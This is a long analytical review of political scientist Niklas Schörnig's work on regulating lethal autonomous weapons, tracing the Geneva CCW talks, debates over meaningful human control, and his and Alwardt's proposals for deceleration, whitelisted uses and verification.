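# Niklas Schörnig on Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Meaningful Human Control

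## Schörnig's early work and the start of the Geneva talks, 2010–2018

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 states have discussed at the United Nations in Geneva whether to regulate or ban them. Niklas Schörnig, a political scientist and economist at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), was writing about such weapons before the talks began. He took his doctorate in Frankfurt in 2005 with a dissertation on American defence industrial policy and has been a senior research fellow at PRIF since then, according to the author's note in *Emerging Technologies*, a course unit by Schoernig and Sauer. His work covers drones, military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and arms control.

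Schörnig takes a side in the debate he studies. By 2012 he and his co-author Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers who want limits on armed robots. The physicist Jürgen Altmann, also of ICRAC, said in an interview that the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) put online that the group aimed to prevent an unconstrained arms race. It wanted the main arms-producing states to accept mutual limits, with adequate verification, or ways of checking that states comply. Altmann favoured preventive arms control, which restricts a weapon before anyone develops, buys or uses it. British Pugwash (2010) reported that he pointed to existing treaties with preventive elements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Schörnig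 went on to discuss arms races and verification in nearly everything he wrote about LAWS.

### What counts as autonomous

Schörnig takes his working definition from the US Department of Defense. Its Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. It expressly included weapons that an operator can still override. The definition depends on two functions, selecting a target and attacking it, which the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the critical functions. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not a LAWS as long as a person performs those two functions.

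The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which has protected warships since the late 1970s, shows how awkward this is to apply. It identifies an incoming missile or aircraft and fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at it, which no human gunner could do in the time available. Sauer and Schörnig listed it in *Killer drones* (2012) among the fully autonomous weapons that already existed. But in an essay for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *High-Tech-Kriege* (2013), Schörnig wrote that no state yet had armed, fully autonomous unmanned systems. The two statements are consistent only if a defensive gun that shoots at missiles is not the kind of weapon that worries him. Koch and Schörnig made roughly this distinction in *Autonome Drohnen* (2017). They wrote that defensive systems could meet the Pentagon's definition in a rudimentary way if their crews put them in fully automatic mode, but that no state was using fully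 autonomous weapons against people.

The Israeli Harpy is harder to classify. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until its sensor picks up the signal of an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. The people who launch it choose the area and the type of signal, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. One can call it either a slow homing missile or a weapon that selects its own target. It attacks equipment, but the explosion may also kill people nearby.

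Schörnig gave his answer in *Automatisierte Kriegsführung* ("Automated Warfare"), his essay in *Waffen und Rüstung* (2014), a journal issue by Grebe, Mutschler and colleagues. He saw no sharp technical line between automatic, automated and autonomous behaviour, only differences in complexity and in the number of parameters the software takes into account. He thought it made more sense to look at the task and the degree of human control. An automated system needs a person to complete its task, and an autonomous one does not. This distinction helps, but Schörnig himself noticed a difficulty with it. The German air-defence gun MANTIS has a mode in which the operator no longer has to release the final shot, so the same gun can count as automated or autonomous depending on a setting.

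The legal debate rests on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. Critics of LAWS doubt that software can do either, and many demand meaningful human control (MHC), meaning that a person should understand, be able to direct and be responsible for each use of force. How much control this requires is disputed.

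### The forum in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN convention that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before they came into use on the battlefield, which set a precedent for preventive arms control in the CCW. Members decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a new protocol.

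In November 2013 the members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in May 2014. Relying on Sauer, who had attended as an observer, Schörnig wrote that summer that only five states had called for an immediate ban. No state defended the development of LAWS, although Israel, the Czech Republic and the United States suggested that autonomous weapons might have advantages. Many states, including Germany, France and Britain, supported MHC as a minimum requirement. Schörnig asked straight away what "meaningful" could mean once software has filtered the data and designed the screen a person uses to decide.

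Further informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the CCW's review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body that was open to all member states and also had to decide by consensus. Lack of money delayed its first session from the summer of 2017 to November, and the session lasted only five days. Koch and Schörnig saw no progress over the informal talks, as delegations had largely repeated known positions.

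### Why democracies wanted drones

Schörnig's work on autonomous weapons grew out of his work on drones. In *Robot Warriors* (2010), a PRIF report, he described how reconnaissance drones were being armed and becoming less dependent on remote pilots. He wanted arms control to begin while the West still had its technological lead, but doubted that it would, because Germany and other traditional advocates of arms control were acquiring drones.

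With Sauer he then asked why democracies in particular were ahead. Of 34 countries on a 2011 list of states with medium or heavy drones, 24 scored at least 6 on Polity IV, an index that runs from −10 for strongly autocratic states to 10 for strongly democratic ones. Sauer and Schörnig accepted that wealth, the obvious explanation, plays a part. But they argued that every defence budget has limits, and that the US Army had given up its fast, stealthy Comanche helicopter in 2004 for drones that were then technically inferior. Their article is mainly theoretical. The Comanche is one procurement decision, and they did not test statistically whether democracy matters after accounting for wealth.

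The theory starts from the democratic peace, the observation that democracies hardly ever fight each other. On the usual account, citizens who would bear the burdens of a war are slow to approve one, and liberal norms restrain governments further. Sauer and Schörnig took up their colleague Harald Müller's idea that the same motives can also lead to violence. Voters who dislike casualties may tolerate a war without them, and a government that cares about law may fight more readily if it believes its weapons are precise. Drones seem to save money, protect soldiers and spare civilians, so Sauer and Schörnig described them as an apparent silver bullet for democratic leaders.

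They expected it to backfire. Innovators pay for the research and others copy it cheaply; China had shown around 25 drone models by 2010. A single Predator or Reaper could need up to 170 people to operate it and process its images. Above all, a government that risks no soldiers has less reason to stay out of a war. They cited Libya in 2011, where the Obama administration argued that it did not need authorisation from Congress, partly because the operation put no American troops at risk. The example supports the claim that governments go to war more readily when their soldiers are not at risk, but crewed aircraft also flew in that campaign, so it is better evidence for the effects of distance and air superiority than for the effects of drones.

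"Autonomy begets autonomy", the authors wrote in 2012, in the passage that mattered most for Schörnig's later work. They argued that as combat speeds up, any remaining human involvement becomes a military disadvantage, and the incentive to buy still more autonomous systems becomes overwhelming. From this, they concluded only that a broad public debate was needed, including on arms control. By 2013 Schörnig wanted Germany to immediately use its diplomatic weight for an international ban on autonomous combat systems, because nobody could yet deploy them.

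### How much is left to decide

Schörnig's 2014 essay shifted the question from fully autonomous robots to the human decision to kill. Politicians and officers kept promising that a person would always make that decision, and Schörnig asked how much the person was still deciding.

Schörnig began with the amount of reconnaissance data. According to a senior Pentagon official, sensors in Afghanistan were producing 53 terabytes of it a day in 2011, more than analysts could examine. Assistance software filters this material and shows people only what it classes as relevant. It can also rank targets by threat and recommend which to attack first. Its criteria are set during development, so it may discard an apparently trivial detail that would have made a human analyst suspicious. The operator can at best guess how the software arrived at a recommendation. Schörnig cited research on automation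 bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, even when it looks implausible. This bias grows with workload. An interface that forces the operator to stop and think would help, but faster threats leave less time to do so.

His gravest example was Iran Air flight 655, which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. Schörnig wrote that the ship's AEGIS air-defence system had classified the airliner as an Iranian fighter, and that nobody knew exactly whether the crew had confirmed the attack or merely failed to prevent it. He was wrong on an important point, because the US Navy's inquiry had established that the captain authorised the launch. It had also found that the system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. The case is therefore poor evidence of a machine firing on its own, but it supports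 his wider worry that people under time pressure misjudge what is on their screens.

He then argued that armed forces would find it hard to stop at assistance. The drones of the time flew where the enemy had no air defences. In contested airspace, a satellite link adds a delay of at least a quarter to half a second each way, and an opponent can jam it. He thought controlling the drones from a crewed aircraft nearby would not solve the problem, since the pilot would be overloaded and the aircraft would have less range and endurance than the drones, attract enemy fire, and rely on a radio link that could also be jammed. He concluded that much suggested full autonomy was militarily indispensable in contested airspace. The delay is a reason to automate flying but not necessarily the critical functions, because half a second matters when an aircraft has to dodge a missile and hardly at all when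 someone has to decide whether to bomb a building. Jamming is the stronger argument, because a drone without a link must either go home or carry on alone.

Schörnig quoted the chief scientist of the US Air Force, who had warned in 2010 that adversaries might field highly autonomous systems without the testing that the United States would require. Schörnig thought that even a rumour of this could frighten a government into lowering its own standards, which could lead to a race to the bottom even if nobody intended one. He also warned of accidental war between machines whose programmers know nothing of each other's code, and gave the example of two pricing programs on Amazon that had driven the price of a book about flies above 23 million dollars. For these reasons he supported political efforts to outlaw LAWS, though he admitted that inspectors would struggle with a weapon whose autonomy lies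 in its software.

### Just war theory, with Bernhard Koch

Koch and Schörnig wrote the 2017 article together and did not sign individual parts, but their other writings show how their approaches differed. Koch is an ethicist at the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg who has published on theories of just war. In 2013, Schörnig had cited Koch's view that ethical judgements apply to actions, characters and virtues, so that applying them to things is a category mistake. This view does not by itself lead to a ban on any weapon. Schörnig's own case for a ban, in the same 2013 essay, rested on unanswered questions of law, responsibility and security and on the chance to act before the weapons were deployed.

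Koch and Schörnig compared two versions of just war theory. In the traditional version, which they associate with the philosopher Michael Walzer, war is a contest between political communities, and soldiers on both sides have equal rights. An armed drone is then acceptable if there really is an armed conflict and the attack respects the law. The same holds for a LAWS, provided it can tell combatants from civilians. The revisionist version, associated with Jeff McMahan, judges killing in war by the rules of individual self-defence. Force is permissible only against someone who is liable to attack, and only if nothing milder would stop them. A drone can watch or kill, but it cannot take the milder step of making an arrest. Shooting first is even harder to justify for an autonomous robot, which has no life of its own to protect. But the revisionist version can also favour a precise weapon used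 from far away, because a legitimate defender need not accept extra danger and must keep the danger to bystanders low.

The authors were equally cautious about the popular objections. They found the claim that machines must not "decide" over life and death confusingly worded, because a machine does not decide in the human sense. In response to the objection that nobody would be responsible for a robot's mistakes, they argued that fewer mistakes might be worth more than having someone to blame, and noted that societies can assign responsibility by law. They thought the main objection was possibly that nobody knows what happens when two autonomous weapon systems meet, and that the systems might set off a cascade of attacks. They argued that a principle of precaution should apply where the potential damage is that large and falls on people who gain nothing from the weapon. Koch and Schörnig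 had already built a 2015 position paper for the church commission Justitia et Pax Europa around this point, so one can fairly attribute this view to both.

### The cycle of acceleration

Schörnig's short policy paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2018) put the security argument first. States were competing for leadership in AI, and China aimed to lead the world by 2030. Much of the technology had both civilian and military uses, and its uses extended well beyond killer robots to data analysis, networks and swarms. Germany's Sachsen-class frigates, for instance, could track more than 1,000 airborne targets at once. In Geneva, critics objected to LAWS on grounds of IHL and human dignity, Russia called talk of a ban premature, and the United States suggested that LAWS might even improve compliance with the law. Schörnig thought two security problems were receiving too little attention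 there.

One of Schörnig's concerns was speed. Computers and networks quicken the pace of battle, so commanders have more data to consider and less time to consider it. To remain able to decide at all, they hand more steps to computers, which quickens the pace again and creates pressure to hand over still more. Schörnig called this a vicious cycle of acceleration. It makes people less able to think critically about a crisis during it, and he saw it as a threat to strategic stability between opponents. He noted, citing Altmann and Sauer, that arms control had often aimed to slow critical processes deliberately.

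The cycle extends the short remark of 2012 from weapons to the whole chain of military decisions. It is a convincing account of incentives, but the paper offers no case in which two armed forces have actually driven each other through it. The literature behind it was also new. Altmann and Sauer (2017) wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the effect of such weapons on peace and stability had so far received comparatively little systematic attention.

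The other problem was unforeseen behaviour. The more armed forces depend on algorithms, the more likely it is that a system will do something its users did not expect, or that an opponent will find a weakness in it. Schörnig had doubts about how reliable such systems would be in a crisis, under extreme conditions, and how well they would withstand outside manipulation. Attackers had already broken into systems that experts once considered secure.

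He still saw a role for AI in security policy. It could make verification faster and more accurate, and so deter states from cheating. Software might search trade data for signs that someone was acquiring weapons of mass destruction, or help ground-penetrating radar find landmines. Neither use solves the problem he had described in 2014 and again with Koch, that inspectors would have to establish what a weapon's software does.

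He nevertheless urged politicians, researchers and officers to discuss the benefits and dangers of military AI more openly, and states to redouble their efforts to negotiate a ban on LAWS and resolve the debate. He thought agreement likely only if the industry representatives who had already spoken out against LAWS joined the talks and contributed their technical knowledge. "It would be worth a try", he wrote. However, a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would only partly address the problem he described. It would not cover the software that filters data, ranks threats and recommends attacks, which by his own account causes much of the acceleration.

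## Why the talks stalled: Alwardt and Schörnig's explanation, 2021–22

By 2021, three years after Schörnig called for a ban on LAWS, negotiations on one had not begun. He and Christian Alwardt, an arms control researcher in Hamburg, tried to explain why in "A necessary step back? Recovering the security perspective in the debate on lethal autonomy". The article belongs to a 2021 journal volume but came out in 2022, so other authors cite it under both years. It covers events up to the summer of 2021. They argue that campaigners brought autonomous weapons before the UN with legal and ethical arguments, which did not persuade the states with the most advanced armed forces. Security arguments, which might have persuaded those states, had meanwhile received less attention.

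### How the campaign rose and slowed

Four academics founded ICRAC in 2009: Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Its members concentrated on international security and IHL. The group warned of dangers "to peace and international security and to civilians" in the first sentence of its founding statement, which Rosert and Sauer quote in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

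In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for urgent consideration of the "legal, ethical and moral implications" of robotic weapons. He did not list security, and Alwardt and Schörnig think that non-governmental organisations (NGOs) adopted his framing. Human Rights Watch became the first major NGO to publish on the subject, with a report in 2012. A writer on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, welcomed the report for sharpening the case. The writer noted that earlier arguments had ranged from "robots can't discriminate" to "robots make wars more likely". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also formed in 2012, with 7 organisations, and had 165 by August 2020. Its members had good reason to trust humanitarian arguments, which had already helped to win bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

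In 2013 Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, reported on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the UN Human Rights Council, where states discussed the issue for the first time. A French initiative then moved it to the CCW. Alwardt and Schörnig doubt that this was a turn towards security, as some scholars have described it, since the CCW deals mainly with the humanitarian effects of weapons. The CCW suited the campaign's arguments, and NGOs and academics, as well as diplomats, could speak at the informal meetings. The NGOs celebrated when the members set up the GGE in 2016.

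The talks lost momentum from 2017 or 2018. Delegations exchanged familiar arguments, and campaigners began to talk openly about leaving the CCW. The main result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the members adopted in November 2019. Among other things, they affirm that IHL applies to LAWS, that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that the interaction between people and machines should ensure compliance with the law. The German Foreign Office called the principles an important milestone, while the NGO Article 36 thought them vague and redundant. Sauer (2021) pointed out in *Stepping back from the brink* that five of the eleven are legal and none mentions ethics. The principles also left open whether LAWS require new law.

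Alwardt and Schörnig see three camps among states. Some want a legally binding ban, and others think existing law is enough. A group in between, which includes Germany, favours a political declaration without legal force. Supporters of a ban find this too weak, and states that want to push the technology further don't welcome it either. Only 30 states openly backed the ban, 26 of them CCW members by Sauer's count. The United States, Russia and India were not among them, and Alwardt and Schörnig call China's support debatable.

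The figure of 30 understates the demand for new law. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who followed the GGE's September 2020 session, reports in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the Non-Aligned Movement, which has some 120 member states, also argued for a legally binding instrument. She reports that Australia, India, Israel, Britain and the United States said it would be counterproductive. This fits Alwardt and Schörnig's diagnosis rather well, because the obstacle was a fairly small group of states with strong military interests.

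The pandemic and the consensus rule also help explain the delay. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared* lists the pandemic first among the reasons the campaign did not leave the CCW after a single failed attempt, as its predecessors had. The GGE did lose a session to COVID-19 in 2020, and Bruun suspected that Russia, which stayed away from the September meeting, was using the dispute over online meetings to hold up the process. But the talks had lost momentum at least a year before the pandemic. The consensus rule matters more, because even a better argument would have had to persuade every major power, including Russia.

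### Why law and ethics did not persuade the leading powers

Critics of LAWS argue on legal grounds that software would have difficulty distinguishing civilians from combatants. They also doubt that it can recognise a surrender, regard the rules of IHL as too dependent on context to translate into code, and warn that systems which learn from data can behave unpredictably. Alwardt and Schörnig do not dismiss these objections, but they worry about how much the legal case rests on a forecast about technology.

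The roboticist Ronald Arkin concedes that machines will never comply perfectly, but thinks they may one day do at least as well as human soldiers. Sauer reports the usual reasoning that a machine feels no fear or wish for revenge, and can hold its fire because it has no instinct to protect itself. The US delegation adopted this argument in Geneva. Part of the critics' case was already weakening by then. Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, found that machines might now observe and recognise better than people, although their judgement remained much more limited.

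Supporters can also restrict LAWS to places where the weapons would have little chance of breaking the law. An autonomous submarine that hunts crewed enemy submarines is unlikely to meet any civilians. Even Sparrow, one of ICRAC's founders, accepts that such cases exist.

Alwardt and Schörnig then pose a dilemma. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which the NGO took its name, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. If LAWS cannot comply with IHL, they fail this check and are already illegal, so there seems little reason to negotiate a new ban. If they pass, the legal objection to them no longer holds.

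The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because a treaty could still add a common standard. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result, and Bruun reports that Chile and Switzerland complained about this lack of transparency. The United States, India and Israel have not joined the protocol. A weapon may also be lawful at sea and unlawful in a city, so passing a review does not make every use of it lawful. But Alwardt and Schörnig are right that a government that trusts its own lawyers will see little reason to accept a common standard.

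The ethical argument does not depend on what machines can do. Heyns asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. Rosert and Sauer argue that a machine that kills reduces its victim to a data point, which violates the dignity of soldiers as much as that of civilians. They answer the objection that the victim is dead either way by saying that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society in which killing burdens nobody's conscience may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms.

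Alwardt and Schörnig leave the philosophical question about dignity open, but they point out that landmines and booby traps also kill without a human decision at that moment. Critics have condemned those weapons harshly but rarely for violating dignity, which makes it unclear how much human involvement dignity requires. Their larger doubt is political, because states that expect a military advantage have remained unimpressed, and the technologically advanced ones tend to treat law and ethics as matters for national decision.

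Rosert and Sauer count on public pressure instead, because most people react to LAWS viscerally. In the Campaign's 2018 survey, which Sauer cites, 61% of respondents worldwide opposed LAWS, including 52% in the United States, 59% in China and 60% in Russia. Opponents objected mainly because LAWS would cross a moral line, and much less because of legal problems or the risk of escalation. But none of these three governments had agreed to a comprehensive ban by 2021. The survey is good evidence that the dignity argument is popular, but it does not yet show that the argument changes a major power's policy.

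### The blinding laser precedent

Supporters of a ban often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Humanitarian arguments did bring about that protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and persuaded governments that permanently blinding soldiers was a cruel method of war. The United States, which had opposed banning the lasers, became one of the leading supporters of a ban on them.

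But they gave up little by accepting the ban. Alwardt and Schörnig stress that the weapon had hardly any military value, and Sauer calls it an "exotic niche capability". Washington and London also succeeded in limiting the protocol to lasers designed to blind permanently, so armed forces kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

Autonomy promises far more military advantage than blinding lasers did. In August 2020 an AI beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight staged by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and reports of a similar Chinese experiment followed a year later. Alwardt and Schörnig point out that the simulated airspace was highly controlled, but such results still raise expectations. They quote Harald Müller's view that military planners will not give up a new technology for arms control before they can fully assess its potential.

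Alwardt and Schörnig's other example of preventive arms control, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, supports their argument better. In the treaty, which lapsed in 2002, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences that both wanted, because those defences threatened the stability between them. The treaty was only partly preventive, since both countries had already started building the defences.

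### The dispute over meaningful human control

Nearly all the states in Geneva agreed that people should keep some form of control over autonomous weapons. Supporters of MHC saw it as a way out of the quarrel over definitions. A treaty would state what a person must know and do whenever a weapon attacks, so it would not have to describe a forbidden class of weapon. This requirement would also secure compliance with IHL and leave someone responsible.

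Alwardt and Schörnig object that this only moves the dispute, because states that could not define "autonomy" would now have to define "meaningful". In an early paper on the concept, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) acknowledged that they had left its particulars open and that the line would be "political, rather than purely technical". States also disagreed about the rest of the phrase. Bruun reports that in 2020 Brazil and a largely European group preferred "human control", while Britain and the United States preferred "human–machine teaming".

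A legal standard can be vague and still work. International humanitarian law already relies on proportionality, which nobody can calculate. Rosert and Sauer use this point to defend the concept of dignity, and it also applies to meaningful human control.

Alwardt and Schörnig next raise a more troubling objection, which suggests that armed forces may already lack meaningful control. They take their example, an airstrike, from Ekelhof (2019), *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*. Merel Ekelhof, whose research draws on conversations with more than 50 practitioners, had described such a mission step by step in a post for the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018). An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have approved the target before take-off. The pilot receives a description of the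 compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm and a recommendation of weapons, then flies within range and releases a satellite-guided bomb when the computer suggests. The pilot typically does not confirm the target by eye, and never gathers intelligence about it or examines whether the attack is lawful.

Alwardt and Schörnig add air combat beyond visual range and the assistance software that Schörnig had described in 2014. They conclude that reality has already overtaken meaningful human control in at least some cases.

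Ekelhof herself drew a somewhat different lesson. She thought that asking whether the pilot has meaningful control might be the wrong question, because control is spread over everyone who develops, approves and carries out the attack. In her view, the armed forces as an organisation still control the strike. One of the originators of MHC argues similarly in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that the concept never meant physical control of the weapon and includes the processes and doctrine through which people manage war. The F-16 example is therefore a stronger objection to a narrow version of MHC, which considers only the operator and the weapon, than to a broad one. But the broad version is easier to satisfy, so a government could claim that an officer who approved a list of targets the day before had exercised all the control required.

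Alwardt and Schörnig fear that states will either reject meaningful human control (MHC) as too radical or accept it but strip it of the meaning that NGOs give it. *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, shows how the second could happen. It argues that one proposed element of MHC, the duty to obtain information about the context of an attack, adds nothing to existing law.

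As a last objection, Alwardt and Schörnig find it doubtful, "to say the least", that armed forces would accept human delay again where automation has already removed it, as in the guns that defend warships.

Sauer responds that the control required depends on the circumstances. A frigate's defensive system can count as under human control if it fires only at incoming missiles, in uncluttered waters and for brief periods. But for a tank gun in a city, a person who understands the situation should trigger every shot. This approach largely meets the objection about speed, because it still permits the fastest defensive weapons. However, it makes a treaty harder to write, because states would have to agree on standards for many kinds of weapons and settings. Sauer suggests that they begin by sharing case studies.

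In a 2017 paper for PRIF, Schörnig's own institute, Elvira Rosert proposed that states make MHC a general principle of IHL. A positive duty to keep control would leave fewer loopholes than a list of forbidden weapons, and she regarded the emerging agreement on control as considerable progress in itself. Alwardt and Schörnig reply that an abstract principle may not be enough without criteria that others can check. This is their best point against MHC, because a government that fears its rivals will cheat gains little from their promise to keep control meaningful.

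### The neglected security case

Alwardt and Schörnig thought the Geneva talks lacked an argument that Altmann and Sauer had made in 2017, that LAWS endanger the states that build them. This argument has practical advantages in a negotiation because it does not depend on a precise definition of autonomy or on whether a weapon is lethal, and it concerns all states, whatever they think about law and ethics. It also starts from speed, the quality that makes automation attractive to armed forces.

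Alwardt and Schörnig fear the arms race Schörnig had described in 2014 and 2018, in which one side automates because the other is faster, or is rumoured to be. During the Cold War, negotiators could count missiles and tanks and aim for parity. The strength of networked forces is harder to judge from outside, so each side has to guess what the other can do.

Speed also threatens crisis stability, a condition in which neither side feels pushed to strike first or escalates by mistake. A software error or a network intruder could distort commanders' picture of events and lead to an attack that no government intended. Alwardt and Schörnig give no example of this happening.

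As evidence, Sauer cites a war game by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which players set their forces to "full auto" to signal resolve. In one case, the systems reacted to an unforeseen situation with force that the players had not intended. He also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, partly on a gut feeling. (Sauer places this during NATO's Able Archer exercise, but it happened several weeks earlier.) The war game shows that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Petrov's case involved nuclear early warning, so it supports Alwardt and Schörnig's general concern about rapid automated decisions more than it supports a case against LAWS in particular.

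The risk of proliferation may be the best argument for persuading a state that is ahead to accept limits. Software is easy to copy and hard to contain, and much of the underlying technology comes from civilian companies. Sauer expects LAWS to spread as drones did. Armed drones were already in the hands of 38 countries, as well as Hezbollah, the Houthis and other armed groups. States that fall behind may acquire LAWS themselves, respond with cyberattacks or rely more on nuclear weapons. A technological lead is unlikely to last, so it is a poor reason to refuse limits.

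Alwardt and Schörnig admit that the logic of stability is harder to grasp than the idea that it is wrong for a machine to kill a person. American and Soviet leaders had to learn that logic during the Cold War. Alwardt and Schörnig think that many governments have since forgotten it and that others, such as China's and India's, never had the same exposure to it.

It is harder to show that this neglect caused the deadlock. According to Bruun, the Non-Aligned Movement warned the GGE in 2020 about arms races, hacking and proliferation to armed groups, and Pakistan argued that states with LAWS would go to war more readily. Australia, France, Israel, Japan and the United States answered that the technology could improve decisions and reduce human error. Sauer also sees signs that the United States and China understand the strategic risks. The Chinese term "battlefield singularity" describes a war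 too fast for human thought, yet both countries continue to compete in military AI. So the leading powers had heard at least part of the security argument, and it had persuaded them no more than the other arguments had. Alwardt and Schörnig can fairly reply that nobody had presented it to them systematically, but that leaves their main claim untested.

Rosert and Sauer start from the same weakness in the legal argument. They warn that technical progress might one day undermine the claim that LAWS cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, although they think this unlikely. They would therefore put human dignity first and win over the public, whereas Alwardt and Schörnig want to persuade the governments of the major powers by appealing to their self-interest.

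The two approaches also apply to different weapons. Dignity is a reason to forbid any machine from choosing to kill a person, but it gives little reason to ban robot boats that attack only other robots. The security argument covers those boats if they could escalate a crisis, but it applies less to a slow weapon that kills people without disturbing the balance between states. One can use both, as Sauer did in 2021, when he set out the strategic risks before turning to dignity and told the great powers that regulation was in their own interest. Alwardt and Schörnig accept that their appeal to self-interest has drawbacks. A government that limits its weapons for its own security will want to keep those it considers useful and safe, and will want proof that its rivals are limiting theirs.

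## What Alwardt and Schörnig proposed: slower decisions, permitted uses and verification

Alwardt and Schörnig think LAWS "should be regulated or even banned", but they accept that a complete ban may be unachievable for now. They think states must either settle for restrictions or put far more effort into verification, so that stricter limits become acceptable, if arms control is to respect their security interests. This was something of a retreat for Schörnig, who had called for a ban in 2013 and again in 2018.

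The article offers two fairly short proposals, not a draft treaty. One is to slow down military decisions, and the other is to list the situations in which states may use autonomous weapons.

### Slowing decisions down

Supporters of MHC usually assume that human control will slow military operations. Alwardt and Schörnig instead want a treaty to aim mainly for deceleration, the deliberate slowing of military decisions and operations, with human control as a welcome consequence. They argue that if armed forces automate mainly because they fear being slower than an opponent, a speed limit that binds both sides removes much of the pressure to automate. States might therefore find it easier to agree on binding speed limits for certain military actions than on what makes human control meaningful. Alwardt and Schörnig do not suggest a figure for any such limit.

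Alwardt and Schörnig want states to slow time-critical procedures artificially wherever automated or autonomous weapons are involved. Arms control has slowed armies before. Where a treaty limits the troops in a region, an attacker must first bring in more, which takes time and attracts attention. The closest model in the article is the de-alerting of nuclear weapons. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles must put them together before it can launch, which gives its leaders time to reconsider. Alwardt and Schörnig also want states not to base any military action on untested, purely computer-based analysis. That rule would cover the assistance software that had worried Schörnig since 2014.

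The nuclear model does not transfer easily, because reassembling a missile is physical work, while a delay in a weapon's software is only a setting. In *Konventionelle Rüstungskontrolle und neue Technologien* (2020), a study for the Metis strategy institute at the Bundeswehr University, Frank Sauer writes that one click in the operator's interface may decide how far a weapon depends on human control, and so how fast it can operate. A state could respect a speed limit in peacetime and remove it on the first day of a war. Waiting also carries little risk for a nuclear power if its weapons would survive a first strike, but a ship under missile attack may be destroyed while it waits.

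Alwardt and Schörnig see another advantage in starting with speed, because people might become faster too. If drugs or implants made soldiers think and act more quickly, a human would still be in control, but a crisis could escalate just as fast. Sauer's study describes one way this could happen, through a brain-computer interface. People still judge confusing situations better than machines do, and such an interface would let them select and fire weapons much faster than they could by hand at a console, perhaps almost by reflex. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for ICRAC, had already suggested that a treaty might prohibit this kind of control.

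The example shows that decisions under human control can still be fast. Slow decisions can also lack human control. A Harpy can circle for hours without anyone approving its target, and an operator with plenty of time may still not check the computer's recommendation. Alwardt and Schörnig overstate the case when they write that only verifiable deceleration can guarantee MHC. Extra time makes judgement possible, but a treaty would still have to require someone to exercise it.

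Alwardt and Schörnig concede that states that gain from speed may refuse, but they answer that others will catch up one day. Two years later, Alwardt and Kühne (2023), in *Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz als Game Changer?*, still described the leading states as focused on immediate military advantage and inclined to treat future risks as manageable. The argument about catching up may well be correct, but a government that acted on it would accept a definite loss now to avoid a possible one later.

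### Permitted and prohibited uses

The other proposal is a set of international rules of engagement. States would agree on "whitelist scenarios" in which they may use autonomous weapons under specific directives. Alwardt and Schörnig give two examples, defending a perimeter within a clearly defined battlefield and air combat against other uncrewed systems. They would prohibit autonomous weapons in cities and other highly dynamic environments, in scenarios that would destabilise a crisis, and for the targeted killing of people. The scenarios would have to be the same for every state, and somebody would have to monitor compliance.

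Alwardt had worked out much of this beforehand. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, argued that rules about use avoid two problems that rules about hardware cannot. Many components of uncrewed weapons are civilian products, and a drone may reveal its military purpose only when somebody uses it as a weapon. He proposed to judge each scenario by four factors:

- what the weapon can do technically
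- what the operation is meant to achieve
- how complex the surroundings are
- how much control people have

His example of a problematic combination is a weapon with simple sensors and little computing power that hunts enemies in a city while no human operates or monitors it. States could respond by restricting the place, the type of operation or the weapon's capabilities, or by reserving certain decisions for people.

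In the same text Alwardt considered a more radical rule, under which engineers would program uncrewed weapons never to select or kill a human being by themselves. An operator who wanted to kill would have to take full control. In many existing designs the operator can only veto what the machine is about to do. Under the rule, the operator would have to act to kill rather than to prevent a killing, which would also slow the decision. Alwardt admitted that nobody knew how to make such programming secure and verifiable, and that it remained science fiction for the time being.

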